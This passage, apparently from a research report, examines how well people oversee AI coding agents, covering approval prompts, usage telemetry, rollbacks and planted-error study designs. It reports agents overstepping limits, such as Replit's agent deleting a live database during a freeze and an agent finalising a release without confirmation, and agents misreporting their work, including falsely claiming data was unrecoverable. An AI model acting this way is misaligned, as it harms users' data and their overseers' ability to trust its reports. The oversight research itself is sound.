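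A record that a user opened a diff shows only that the changes were on the screen. The editor may have opened the diff automatically, or the user may have looked only at the first file. Scrolling data gives a little more evidence of how much the user viewed. Asking a question about the changes, or planting a small fault in them, would test whether the user understood them.

Usage records are at least as likely to miss checking that happened as to suggest checking that didn't. Anthropic recommends Claude Code's mode that accepts edits automatically to people who want to review changes afterwards in their editor or with git. Someone who follows that advice may use a program that sends Anthropic no data to read every changed line, and their Claude Code records would look just like those of someone who never reads the changes.

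Edits to the agent's work are stronger evidence that someone looked at it, provided the records show who made them. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a proposal for measuring how companies use AI, notes that a system can recognise an override only if it links a later human action to an earlier piece of the agent's output, and that production systems often don't record this link. Without it, a developer who rewrites a faulty function by hand appears to have accepted the function and then made an unrelated edit.

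Researchers can measure how much of an agent's code survives without identifying each edit. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which 44% of agent-written code reached the final commits. The other 56% could include errors that users caught, but also temporary test scripts, code that the agent itself replaced, and features that users no longer wanted. The surviving 44% may include code that nobody read. To use survival as a measure of checking, researchers would have to judge how much code was faulty in samples of both the discarded and the surviving code, without knowing which was which.

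*Adoption Telemetry* suggests another warning sign, which it calls rubber-stamping, when agents complete more work without review and review rates fall. The same pattern would appear if users' agents had become reliable. Only an independent measure of the errors that got through would show whether users were rubber-stamping or the agents had become reliable.

### Reading leaves no trace

All these signals depend on the user doing something the computer can register, and much of checking involves no such action. The documentation for Claude Code's active-time counter mentions reading responses, but the portion assigned to the user is for keyboard interactions. A developer who thinks hard about a command without typing may add little to that portion. In the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent a smaller share of their time typing on tasks where they fixed the hidden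 defect, so better checking might appear less active on a measure based on typing.

Usage records also don't show review done in another program or by another person. Other records could show it, but often nobody keeps them. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited what their agents did.

Usage records also depend on who chooses to use a tool and for which tasks, and company policy can suddenly change both. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined Microsoft engineers who had access to both Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The researchers ended their analysis on 29 April 2026 because Microsoft announced soon afterwards that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences. In later records, engineers forced to switch would have looked like people who preferred Copilot. Copilot's approval rate in those weeks would also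 have been misleading, because its new users would have brought habits from Claude Code.

### When a model writes the labels

Nobody can read millions of sessions, and privacy rules often forbid reading even a few, so companies have a model classify them. The model's errors then affect the results. For the February 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions on the API, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. When Anthropic checked some of the labels, it found that in nearly all the errors Claude had reported a human in the loop when there was none. A transcript may contain the words of someone who isn't steering the agent, such as the writer of a message the agent is moderating.

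The true share is therefore lower than 73%, but how much lower depends on how often Claude makes this mistake. The true share is 66% if Claude reports a human in 20% of the cases that have none, and 46% if it does so in half of them.

Comparisons between labelled groups are less reliable than they look. The shares of actions with human involvement, 87% in the simplest tasks and 67% in highly complex ones, are upper limits, but the true gap between them could be larger or smaller than 20 points. If Claude wrongly reported human involvement in half of the simple cases that had none, and never made that mistake in the complex ones, the true figures would be 74% and 67%, a gap of seven points.

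The wording of the question can also create findings. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one every time, however trivial. It strongly advises against drawing conclusions about harm from such questions and recommends offering "nothing notable" as an answer. Questions about checking need the same care. A model asked why a user interrupted the agent will usually give a reason, so a user who pressed the wrong key may be counted as having corrected the agent.

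In usage logs, a model's messages can be mistaken for a person's. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated working time from the messages that seven METR staff members had typed. When people have Claude Code start further sessions, its messages to those sessions can look as though a user typed them. A check of 100 messages from the most advanced user found no obvious mistakes, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. The check took little effort, and companies could report a similar one for any count of what "users" did.

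### Did manual approval let through more harm?

Anthropic's August article compares outcomes as well as approval rates. Between May and June 2026, the company took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model rated the harm in each from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. It also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

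This is the most relevant field evidence, since it concerns real damage to real projects. But each percentage is a share of flagged sessions, so it depends on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged. If each mode had 100,000 sessions and 63 of them were harmful, the two modes would be equally dangerous. Suppose the pipeline flagged all the harmful sessions. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of those would be harmful. If it flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because a blocked action can itself trigger a flag, only 2.4% would be. The bias could also go the other way and make auto mode's advantage look smaller than it is. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing how many sessions of each kind it started with, how many the pipeline flagged, and why.

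The comparison also depends on what work people did in each mode. Auto mode was optional at the time, so if users followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes themselves, manual sessions contained more of the work in which severe harm is possible. Suppose 10% of flagged sessions on production systems involve severe harm and 1% of other flagged sessions do, in either mode. Anthropic would then get its two figures if production work made up 59% of flagged manual sessions and 16% of flagged auto mode sessions. But people may also have given auto mode longer tasks, with more chances for something to go wrong, which would make it look worse than it is.

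It is also unclear how many of the harmful actions in manual sessions a person had approved. A standing rule allowing Python could let a harmful script run without a prompt in a manual session, but not in auto mode, which ignores such rules. Part of auto mode's advantage may therefore come from ignoring rules that users had set months earlier, and that part would be weak evidence of how well users judge the prompts they do see.

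Errors by the model that rated the sessions would not necessarily make auto mode look better. If it wrongly reported severe harm in 2% of harmless sessions in both modes, the true rates would be about 4.4% and 0.4%, a larger ratio than the published one. The comparison could unfairly favour one mode if the error rates differed. For example, the model might treat an action as requested when the transcript shows that the user approved it, and Anthropic doesn't say how the ratings handled such approvals.

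Like the experiment with paid testers, the comparison favors auto mode, which makes it plausible that auto mode prevented some serious harm. But the comparison doesn't support the claim that switching a given user from manual approval to auto mode would cut her risk by more than half.

### What usage records do well

The users in these records have their own work at stake, a condition no laboratory has reproduced for coding agents. When a developer stops a real agent from overwriting her project, a wish to please a researcher can't be the reason.

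The other main advantage of usage records is their scale. An accident that happens once in 100,000 sessions should appear about four times in the 400,000 sessions that Anthropic analysed for its study of expertise, while a laboratory study of 1,000 sessions has a 1% chance of including one. Researchers can learn from such rare cases about failures they would not have thought to invent. Inside Anthropic, an agent whose upload to an internal drive had failed tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Another agent, in a long session, tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster.

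It is still difficult to turn such cases into a rate. Auto mode's 17% miss rate is based on only 52 dangerous actions from real use, so the true rate could be about 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of these actions or someone had flagged it later. The set excludes actions that everyone overlooked, so it can't be used to estimate how many dangerous actions people overlook.

Records collected continuously also show change over time. The longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. A single experiment could not have shown either change. The reason these turns shortened is less certain, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and the new users may have brought smaller tasks.

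### Who can see the records

The companies that sell the agents hold most of this information. An employer can export the records of its own developers, and some developers publish their sessions, but only the company selling an agent can compare all its users. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (2026), the researcher Anka Reuel says "there is no independent source to corroborate" what AI companies publish about usage.

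Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that analyses by AI companies often address the companies' own questions. It describes a pilot that gave research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each access to summaries of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, research accuracy and details that might help people misuse Claude, but the groups were otherwise free to publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted. None of them saw raw conversations, and the data excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers.

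Only METR received Claude Code sessions, and it used them to study how much time agents save. The pilot therefore provided no outside check on the approval rates or the flagged-session comparison.

Commercial interest affects which figures companies publish and when. Anthropic published both approval rates while arguing for auto mode, and a high rate helps the case for replacing prompts, whether or not people read them. Microsoft has a similar interest in its study of command-line agents because it owns GitHub, which sells one of the two products. Even if the figures are accurate, readers see only the comparisons each company chose to make.

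Anthropic has also published results unfavorable to its product, including the 17% miss rate. It has real privacy reasons for withholding the text of commands, but they don't prevent it from publishing totals. It has already graded flagged sessions for harm, so it could report how many of the harmful actions first appeared in a permission prompt and how many of those the user refused.

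## Checking afterwards with version control, tests and undo

A user who approves an agent's actions without reading them may still intend to check the result. A developer can let 30 edits through in ten minutes and then read the finished code before she commits it. That may even be the better use of her time, because agents often rewrite their own work along the way and some of those edits will be gone by the end. After-the-fact checking could therefore make unread approval reasonable, provided four things are true of the action:

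1. It leaves a record.
2. Somebody looks at the record.
3. Looking can reveal the fault.
4. Somebody can undo the effect at an acceptable cost.

All four conditions have to hold for the same action. Suppose that 95% of bad actions leave a record, users look at 80% of those records, they spot the fault in half of those, and they can undo 90% of what they find. Later checking then repairs about 34% of bad actions, although only one of the four steps looks weak. Even this invented figure is higher than the 13.6% of planted commands that Anthropic's testers refused at the prompt. But if the repaired third consists of clumsy edits and the rest includes a deleted customer database, the user's loss far outweighs the reading time saved. The argument therefore has to hold for each kind of action separately.

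### What a commit, a diff, a test suite and a rollback cover

To make a commit, the developer or her agent chooses which changes to include. Git then stores those versions of the files with the author, the time, a short message and a link to the previous commit. It doesn't record the steps between commits, so if the agent broke a file and repaired it before committing, the history shows only the repaired file. The commit stays on the developer's computer until she pushes it to a server. Git normally keeps its history in a hidden folder inside the project, so deleting the whole project also deletes the history, unless a copy exists elsewhere.

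An ordinary git diff shows changed lines but leaves out new files that git isn't tracking yet, so if an agent adds a script, the developer will see it only in git's status list. Diffs also show little about changes inside files that aren't plain text. If the shop's exchange rates had been in an Excel file that git tracked, the diff would have shown the agent's deletion of the file, but a change to one rate would normally have shown up only as a notice that the file was different.

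A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Somebody has to choose the inputs and expected results, which is why the silent defects in the Python experiment could pass every check. When the agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. For example, if the agent mistakenly leaves refunds out of both the balance calculation and the test's expected balance, the test will pass.

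A rollback replaces the current state with an earlier one, and can restore only what a system saved at the time. It may also discard good work done since. Git can reverse one commit and keep the later ones, but if a later commit changed the same lines, the developer has to work out by hand what the file should contain. The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more of this work the developer has to do.

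### Changes outside the project folder

People who let an agent control their whole computer often have no diff to read. Peng and Li (2026), in *What Did It Actually Do?*, interviewed 16 people about OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands, manage files and install add-ons on a user's computer. Some had used it or something similar, and others had only considered it or heard about it. Many didn't know how they would find out what the agent had changed. One worried less about a single disaster than about several small changes that would later make the computer behave differently for no visible reason. Several doubted that uninstalling the agent would remove the packages, settings and saved passwords it had left behind.

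Participants asked for a way to reconstruct the agent's work afterwards, not just more warnings beforehand. One wanted to know what the agent had done and "whether I should undo something".

Peng and Li then built a mock-up of such a record and tested it with 12 other people. In one scenario, a user had asked an agent to get a Python project running, and the agent had also edited the file that configures the user's command line. In another, the agent had finished its task but left a network port open and a program running in the background. Participants examined each scenario with a chat-style summary and a simplified log, and also with the mock-up, which listed the agent's steps, the files and settings it had touched, and the changes that remained.

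| | Summary and log | Detailed record |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions spotted, out of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Score for planning the clean-up, out of 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

With only the summary and log, participants often gave vague plans for cleaning up, such as "I would uninstall it". They more often named the file or program they would deal with when they had the detailed record.

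The test probably overstates how much such a record would help people at home. Participants knew they were supposed to look for trouble, and they all examined the same scenarios twice, so they could use what they had noticed the first time. Peng and Li varied the order, which spreads this advantage between the two displays but doesn't remove it. They also supplied the mock-up with a prepared record. In real use, a display could draw attention to the change to the command-line settings only if the agent's record included it. Still, the result shows that even careful readers can miss a lasting change because the summary leaves it out.

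### How often developers send work back

*SWE-chat* collects coding-agent sessions from developers who installed a logging tool made by the company Entire and agreed to share the logs. The September 2026 release contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. The tool links each session to the commits that followed, so researchers can compare what the agent wrote with what the developer kept.

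They did this by replaying every change the agent made to a file, in order, and marking which lines it had added. Of the lines agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in a commit. People deleted another 29.8% before committing. The agent itself replaced most of the rest, typically because the user had objected to it. In a manual check of 100 deletions, the deleted code was completely gone in 92 cases, so people seldom just moved it to another file.

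Developers objected after the agent had finished about ten times as often as they stopped it midway. They pushed back in 45.7% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken, and interrupted it in 4.5%. Both figures cover only the Claude Code sessions, about two thirds of the collection, and a model identified the pushback.

Pushback shows that someone noticed something, but not necessarily by reading the code. A developer may have run the program and found that a button did nothing. The pushback rate was highest, at 74%, for two groups of requests, one of which was work on the visible parts of websites and apps. This may be because a misplaced button is easier to notice than a missing security check. People may also push back on visible work as a matter of taste, objecting to colours or spacing even when the code is correct.

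The survival rate alone doesn't show how much of the code people read. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its lines survived, compared with 55.9% where people and agents shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher rate may reflect better-targeted code or less scrutiny. The extra security flaws in code written entirely by agents are more consistent with less scrutiny, though the projects may also have differed.

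A bigger problem is that the sample leaves out the most decisive rejections. If a developer throws away everything the agent wrote, she makes no commit and the session never reaches the collection. If such sessions had produced a tenth of all agent-written code, the true survival rate would be 53.5%. Fewer than half of the sessions in the collection could be matched clearly enough to calculate survival at all. The contributors are volunteers who adopted a new tool early and whose code anyone can read. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository.

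The survival rate was lower in the April release, at 44.3%. Agents may have improved over the summer, but a change in who contributed could also account for the rise, since the collection grew from 205 repositories to 707 and the share of sessions with Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%.

These records support the second premise for code, since many developers look at what they get or at least try it out. They are less reassuring about actions that leave the code unchanged. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who reviewed code carefully approved actions without reading them about as often as other developers did. That would be a sensible way to divide their effort only if every risky action eventually showed up in the code they review.

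### Right answers reached the wrong way

Even someone who checks the result carefully may be checking the wrong thing. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to analyse videos of fruit flies and compare how fast they walked with a small light on and off. It should have calculated each fly's average speed and then averaged those figures across the group.

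The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to walk at about the average speed, so the final numbers fell within the margin the laboratory allowed, and the agent passed. The researchers found the fault only when they examined its method. Suppose three flies average 3, 5 and 7 millimetres per second. An agent that uses only the second fly reports the correct mean of 5, but one that uses only the first reports 3. People who check only the result can't distinguish a sound method from a lucky choice, and the same code may give a wrong answer for the next group of flies.

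Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher could check this quickly on a graph. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so the line for one side should rise as the other falls, and if it doesn't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But this check can miss an error of a single video frame. Python counts from zero and MATLAB, another programming language, counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them can attach every label to the neighbouring frame. The code still runs without an error message, and the graph still looks right.

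Both cases come from a team whose job was to find out how agents fail, and that had the time and expertise to do it. They don't show how often such faults occur. They also partly support checking afterwards, since the researchers caught the single-fly shortcut by reviewing a finished run, and the check that failed covered only the output.

Reviewing the whole procedure can take longer than the task is worth. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading the messages at four words a second takes half an hour, and the reader still has to understand why the agents did what they did. An agent's own account of its work is shorter but a poor replacement. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a May 2026 analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, found that 22.6% of the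 problems developers objected to involved an agent misreporting its work, such as by saying a feature worked when it did not.

One response is to involve the user while the agent is working. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built an Excel agent called Pista that stops after each meaningful change, shows the formula it used and lets the user correct that step. Sixteen people did one financial task with Pista and another with a plain agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them.

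Participants noticed an average of 2.12 problems per session with Pista and 1.75 with the plain agent, for totals of 34 and 28 across all 16 people. Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for the difference, and the count includes problems that the tool pointed out. The finished spreadsheets were about equally good, meeting 53% of the requirements with Pista and 50% with the plain agent.

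The paper's stronger claim, that taking part revealed errors that later review would have missed, rests mainly on what participants said. Five said Pista's list of proposed requirements helped them notice discrepancies they would otherwise have overlooked, and one said that a correct result would have been zero had they not gone back to look. They may well be right, but nobody can observe what they would have found in a later review instead. The researchers didn't plant known errors, so there is no way to calculate what share of errors people caught with either agent. Pista also differed from the plain agent in several ways, and its list of requirements appeared before the work began, so some of the benefit may have come from better planning.

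One participant trusted Pista more and therefore "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking. If many people react this way, step-by-step involvement could replace some later checking instead of adding to it. However, participants also understood the work better, giving fuller explanations of what the agent had done. That could help them if a figure later looks odd, because they would know which formula to open first.

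### What people can get back

The table below lists actions by how easy they are to reverse in principle, starting with the easiest. A forced push replaces the shared version of a project on a server with the sender's version, even if this drops colleagues' commits. A secret key is a string of characters that works like a password for a program.

| Action | Where it shows afterwards | What the user can recover |
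|---|---|---|
| Editing a file that git tracks | The diff | The last committed version, but not earlier changes that nobody had committed |
| Installing a package or changing settings outside the project | On the computer, but not in the project's diff | Usually everything, once the user knows what changed |
| Forced push to a shared branch | The project's history on the server | The dropped commits, if the server or a colleague still has a copy |
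| Deleting rows from a live database | Missing data, and the database's logs if it keeps them | The rows in the last backup, possibly at the expense of newer entries |
| Deleting a file that git does not track | Nowhere in git | The file, if a backup or snapshot included it |
| Making a payment | The account statement | The money, if the recipient or bank returns it |
| Publishing a secret key | The public page or commit | Control, by cancelling the key, but not anything a stranger has already taken |
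| Sending an email | The sent folder | Nothing once someone has read it, although the sender can write a correction |

Whether an action leaves a record is separate from whether it can be undone. The sent folder keeps a copy of an email that nobody can take back. Git has no record of a deleted file it never tracked, but a backup from the night before restores the file completely. Preparation can also change where an action belongs in the table. With a snapshot of the folder, the shop developer could treat the deletion of `reports_old` as a minor nuisance.

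The analysis of 20,574 sessions gives a rough idea of how often developers face the harder cases. Of those sessions, 5,785 (28%) come from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence. A model searched the sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done, and found 16,118.

In 90.5% of these episodes, the developer lost only time, effort or trust. In another 8.4%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. The damage was hard to reverse in only 11 episodes, or about one in every 1,900 sessions. A developer who runs five sessions a day would meet such a case about once a year if her work resembled the sample. In one of the 11 episodes, the agent rewrote a project's git history and deleted uncommitted work. In another, it finalised a software release without the confirmation it was supposed to get. Five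 of the 11 affected something outside the project.

When agents in code editors caused damage, 14% of it reached beyond the code they were working on, to the wider project or to outside systems such as a live website. For agents run from the command line, the share was 39%. Command-line agents are more likely to deploy software and call outside services, so more of their work falls in the lower half of the table.

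The count of 11 severe cases is uncertain. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, the model's severity labels matched the judgement of two experts only 64% of the time. With so few severe cases among thousands of mild ones, a handful of wrong labels could double or halve the count.

A larger difficulty is that the analysis includes only episodes that a developer noticed and mentioned to the agent. It misses faults that nobody has found yet and faults that the developer repaired by hand without comment. The results therefore support the claim that most problems developers complain about take little effort to fix, but not that most problems do, because the unnoticed ones may be worse. Among the 1,504 episodes in which the conversation showed a repair, the developer had to object first in 91.5%, and the agent corrected itself in only 3.0%. The 290 public accident reports that Zhong and colleagues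 collected confirm that serious losses happen, but not how often.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Recovery can nearly fail even when the means for it exist, as happened in a widely reported accident in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform that hosts programs written by an agent. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's live database, which according to SaaStr held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

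Lemkin had not approved the deletion. He had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated his instructions to the agent, eleven times in capital letters. Reading permission prompts more carefully would not have saved the data, so he had to rely on what he could do afterwards.

Lemkin asked the agent whether he could get the data back. It wrongly told him that a rollback would not work and that it had "destroyed all database versions". The Stack points out that, according to Replit's documentation, a rollback also reversed changes to the database. Lemkin eventually tried one, and in a post quoted in Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again* he confirmed that it had worked. Fortune (2025) instead describes him as recovering the data manually.

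The four premises held in this case: the platform had saved the data, Lemkin learned of the loss, the damage was plain, and he could reverse it. But he nearly failed to do so because he didn't know that he could. A user has to know that the damage can be undone, and an agent that has just caused an accident is an unreliable source for that. Lemkin later told Fortune that if he had understood this at the time, he would have challenged the agent's account instead of relying on it.

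The agent could reach the live data because the app used one database for both development and real use, which SaaStr hadn't realised. The shared database probably also explains why the rollback worked, since the rollback covered the development environment and so included the live data. SFist (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered Lemkin a refund and announced that the company would separate the two databases.

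That change makes a repeat less likely, but it also means the button Lemkin used would no longer help. According to Replit's current documentation, a rollback restores the app's files, its development database and the agent's memory, but not the live database. To recover live data, the user needs a separate function that can return the database to its state at any second within a set period. The period is seven days by default, and users can shorten it to six hours or switch the function off.

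Restoring a database replaces the live data with an older version, so if an agent deletes some records at noon and the owner restores the database that evening, she also loses the afternoon's orders. Afterwards she can go further back but not forward again. If she wants the code to match the data, she has to restore it separately. Whether she can recover the data can also depend on how soon someone notices the damage. If an agent corrupts a few hundred records and nobody notices for eight days, the default restore period has already run out, though a daily backup may reach further back if she switched that on and is paying for a longer period.

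### What a study of the approval click leaves out

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers and Yan's simulated day both recorded only the decision at the prompt. Yan's participants had no inbox or calendar to inspect afterwards. Missing later checks matters little for a destructive command, but a good deal for a faulty edit, which people can often find and undo.

Suppose an agent proposes 80 faulty edits and 20 destructive commands. A developer refuses 12 of the edits and 3 of the commands at the prompt. Later she reads the diff and reverses half of the 68 edits she had approved, but she can't recover anything that the other 17 commands destroyed. A study that counts only refusals at the prompt would report a catch rate of 15%. Over the whole task, she stopped or repaired 49 of the 100 unwanted actions. Both figures are correct, but they combine edits with commands. Her rate was 58% for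 edits and 15% for commands.

The missing layer can also distort comparisons between products. Suppose a company starts saving a snapshot of the user's files before every command. Users can then approve more commands without reading them at less risk, and some will. A study of approvals would find that they had become worse at catching bad actions, even if they lost fewer files than before. But users may also trust an undo button for actions it doesn't cover. Someone used to rolling back bad edits could approve an email just as quickly, even though no one can stop the email once it's approved.

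## Study designs that combine known errors with real work

To measure how often people catch an agent's errors in real use, researchers need to know which actions are bad, observe people doing their own work, and count every later check as well as the person's response to the approval prompt. Laboratory studies and usage records each fall short on at least one of these requirements.

No field study of AI agents from 2025 or 2026 appears to have met all three conditions. In October 2026, Salerno and colleagues wrote that no study had examined how developers decide on individual permission requests as they arise during work. Their own study used interviews and a survey. But hospitals, airports and employers have long tested people by slipping known cases into their ordinary work.

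### Known cancers in a hospital's daily work

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the regular screening work of 14 radiologists at one hospital. The radiologists had agreed in writing to take part in a study but did not know which cases belonged to it, and none reported recognising one. The added cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%.

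In the clinic, the radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Their false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

A laboratory study alone would have put the catch rate at 88%, but it was 70% in the clinic. Evans and colleagues attribute the gap to cancers being rarer in the clinic. They argue that the radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated when the cases looked like real patients. But the two settings differed in other ways, such as the pressure of clinical work, and the design cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effect of rarity. The rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. The radiologists may therefore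 have been worse at telling the cases apart in the clinic, in addition to requiring more evidence before reporting a cancer, though 50 cancers are too few to be sure.

### Weapons projected into passengers' bags

Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. When a screener presses a button to report a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether the item was planted. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system was set to add a threat to 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew it monitored them.

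The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. In almost 1,200 of these covert tests, screeners found 79% of the items, a lower rate than for the planted images. Screeners who did better on planted images were more likely to find the real items. Detection rates for planted images therefore helped to distinguish good screeners from poor ones but overstated how many real threats they would find.

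One possible reason is that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. Of these, 34% contained a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Their follow-up, *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (2025), found visible flaws in one in six images, but the flaws had little effect on detection compared with other factors.

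Developers may recognize a planted command as fake if it has nothing to do with the agent's task. Before a study begins, researchers could mix the planted prompts with real ones and test whether developers who will not take part can pick them out.

### Simulated phishing at UC San Diego Health

A phishing email imitates a trustworthy sender to get people to click a link or reveal a password. Many employers send harmless imitations to test their staff. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, who received one simulated email a month for eight months in 2023. Employees who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page, except for those in a randomly chosen control group, who saw an ordinary error message.

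On average, the trained groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. In an email about their Outlook password, 1.8% of recipients clicked, compared with 30.8% in one about vacation policy. If the medical centre had sent everyone the vacation email first and the password email last, training would have appeared to cause a large drop in clicks. Comparing trained employees with a control group that received the same emails avoids this mistake.

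A study of agents would probably find equally large differences in how often people catch different commands. Researchers should therefore plant several kinds of command, report a catch rate for each, and choose ones that resemble the mistakes agents really make. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 accident reports that could supply examples.

A low failure rate in each test can also add up to a high risk over time. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once.

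Ho and colleagues also had to remove some clicks because Microsoft's email software had followed the links automatically. In a study of agents, a standing rule or an automated reviewer could similarly answer a planted prompt, so the records must show whether a person answered it.

### Planted prompts and planted edits

In a study of agents, the product could show consenting users a permission prompt for a dangerous command that the agent never proposed. Whatever the user answered, the product would discard the command and let the agent carry on. Unlike the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, these users would be working on their own files and to their own deadlines.

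Researchers would still struggle to plant dangers that only the user can recognise. An outsider would not know, for example, why the shop developer should refuse `rm -r reports_old`. A command to delete the whole home directory is dangerous on anyone's computer, but easier to spot. Software could look for files that git does not track and write a plausible command that targets one of them. That would make the test more realistic, but the software would have to inspect the user's project.

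A planted prompt measures only the check at the prompt, because the product discards the command and leaves nothing for the user to find afterwards. To measure later checks, researchers would have to plant a fault in the agent's code and see whether the user finds it in the diff, when running the tests or before sharing the code. The software would have to remove any remaining fault before it reached anyone else. A study would need both kinds of test, because Wu and colleagues found that many developers who review code carefully still approve actions without close review.

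Two proposals for AI companies include similar measures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording whether people find defects in AI-generated work during review, after review but before production, or after production. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests planting flaws, such as a backdoor in a code change, and counting how many get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. It also suggests measuring the time from the agent's action to a warning, from the warning to a review, and from the review to a repair. Neither proposal reports results for these measures.

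Planted edits disrupt users' work more than planted prompts do. A developer may build an afternoon's work on a faulty function before the software removes the fault. Removing it earlier would limit the disruption, but she could then no longer discover the fault when she runs the finished program. Researchers would have to choose when to remove faults and report the share that users caught by then.

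### Do planted tests make people more careful?

Airports use planted images partly to keep screeners alert, because real weapons are rare. That extra alertness makes the images a less accurate measure of how screeners would behave without them.

Phishing tests can also make people more careful. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. After entering a password on the fake website, some employees saw a training page. Others received an email warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. Employees in a control group were not told that they had failed.

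Among people who failed at least once, 7.9% of the control group (ten people) failed all three tests, compared with 0.7% of those who saw only the training page (one person) and 1.5% of those who received only the warning (two people). The warning taught nothing about phishing but worked about as well as the training, so Lain and colleagues conclude that people benefited from the reminder rather than from the training's content.

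Other studies have found the opposite effect. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees. People who clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not clicked. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people, but clicking and then seeing a training page raised the chance of clicking next time by an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. One explanation is that people became bolder after making a mistake without consequences. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) also found that voluntary training after a failed test did not help and may have made people more likely to fall for phishing.

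Whether a test changes later behaviour therefore seems to depend partly on what people learn from it. In an agent study, a user who approves the planted command would notice nothing unusual, but one who refuses it would believe that the agent had nearly destroyed her files and would probably read the next prompts more closely. The catch rate for later planted prompts would then be too high.

Researchers could avoid this by counting only each person's first planted prompt. They could also give no planted prompts to a random group of users, then compare how often the two groups refuse ordinary prompts afterwards. A difference would show that the planted prompts had changed how people responded.

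### How many prompts a study needs

To estimate a catch rate *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, researchers need about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

independent planted prompts. For a catch rate near 14% and a margin of five percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.14 × 0.86/0.0025, or about 185. Comparing two groups takes more. The table assumes that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

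| Aim | Planted prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate a catch rate near 14% to within 5 points | 185 |
| Estimate it to within 2 points | About 1,160 |
| Detect a difference between 14% and 24% | About 240 in each group |
| Detect a difference between 14% and 19% | About 860 in each group |

Prompts are independent if each goes to a different person. Several prompts to the same person provide less information, because someone who misses one is more likely to miss the next. If each user receives five prompts and the correlation between one user's answers is 0.2, researchers need 333 prompts instead of 185, or 1.8 times as many. They would need only 67 users instead of 185, but would have to deal with the effect of earlier tests on later ones.

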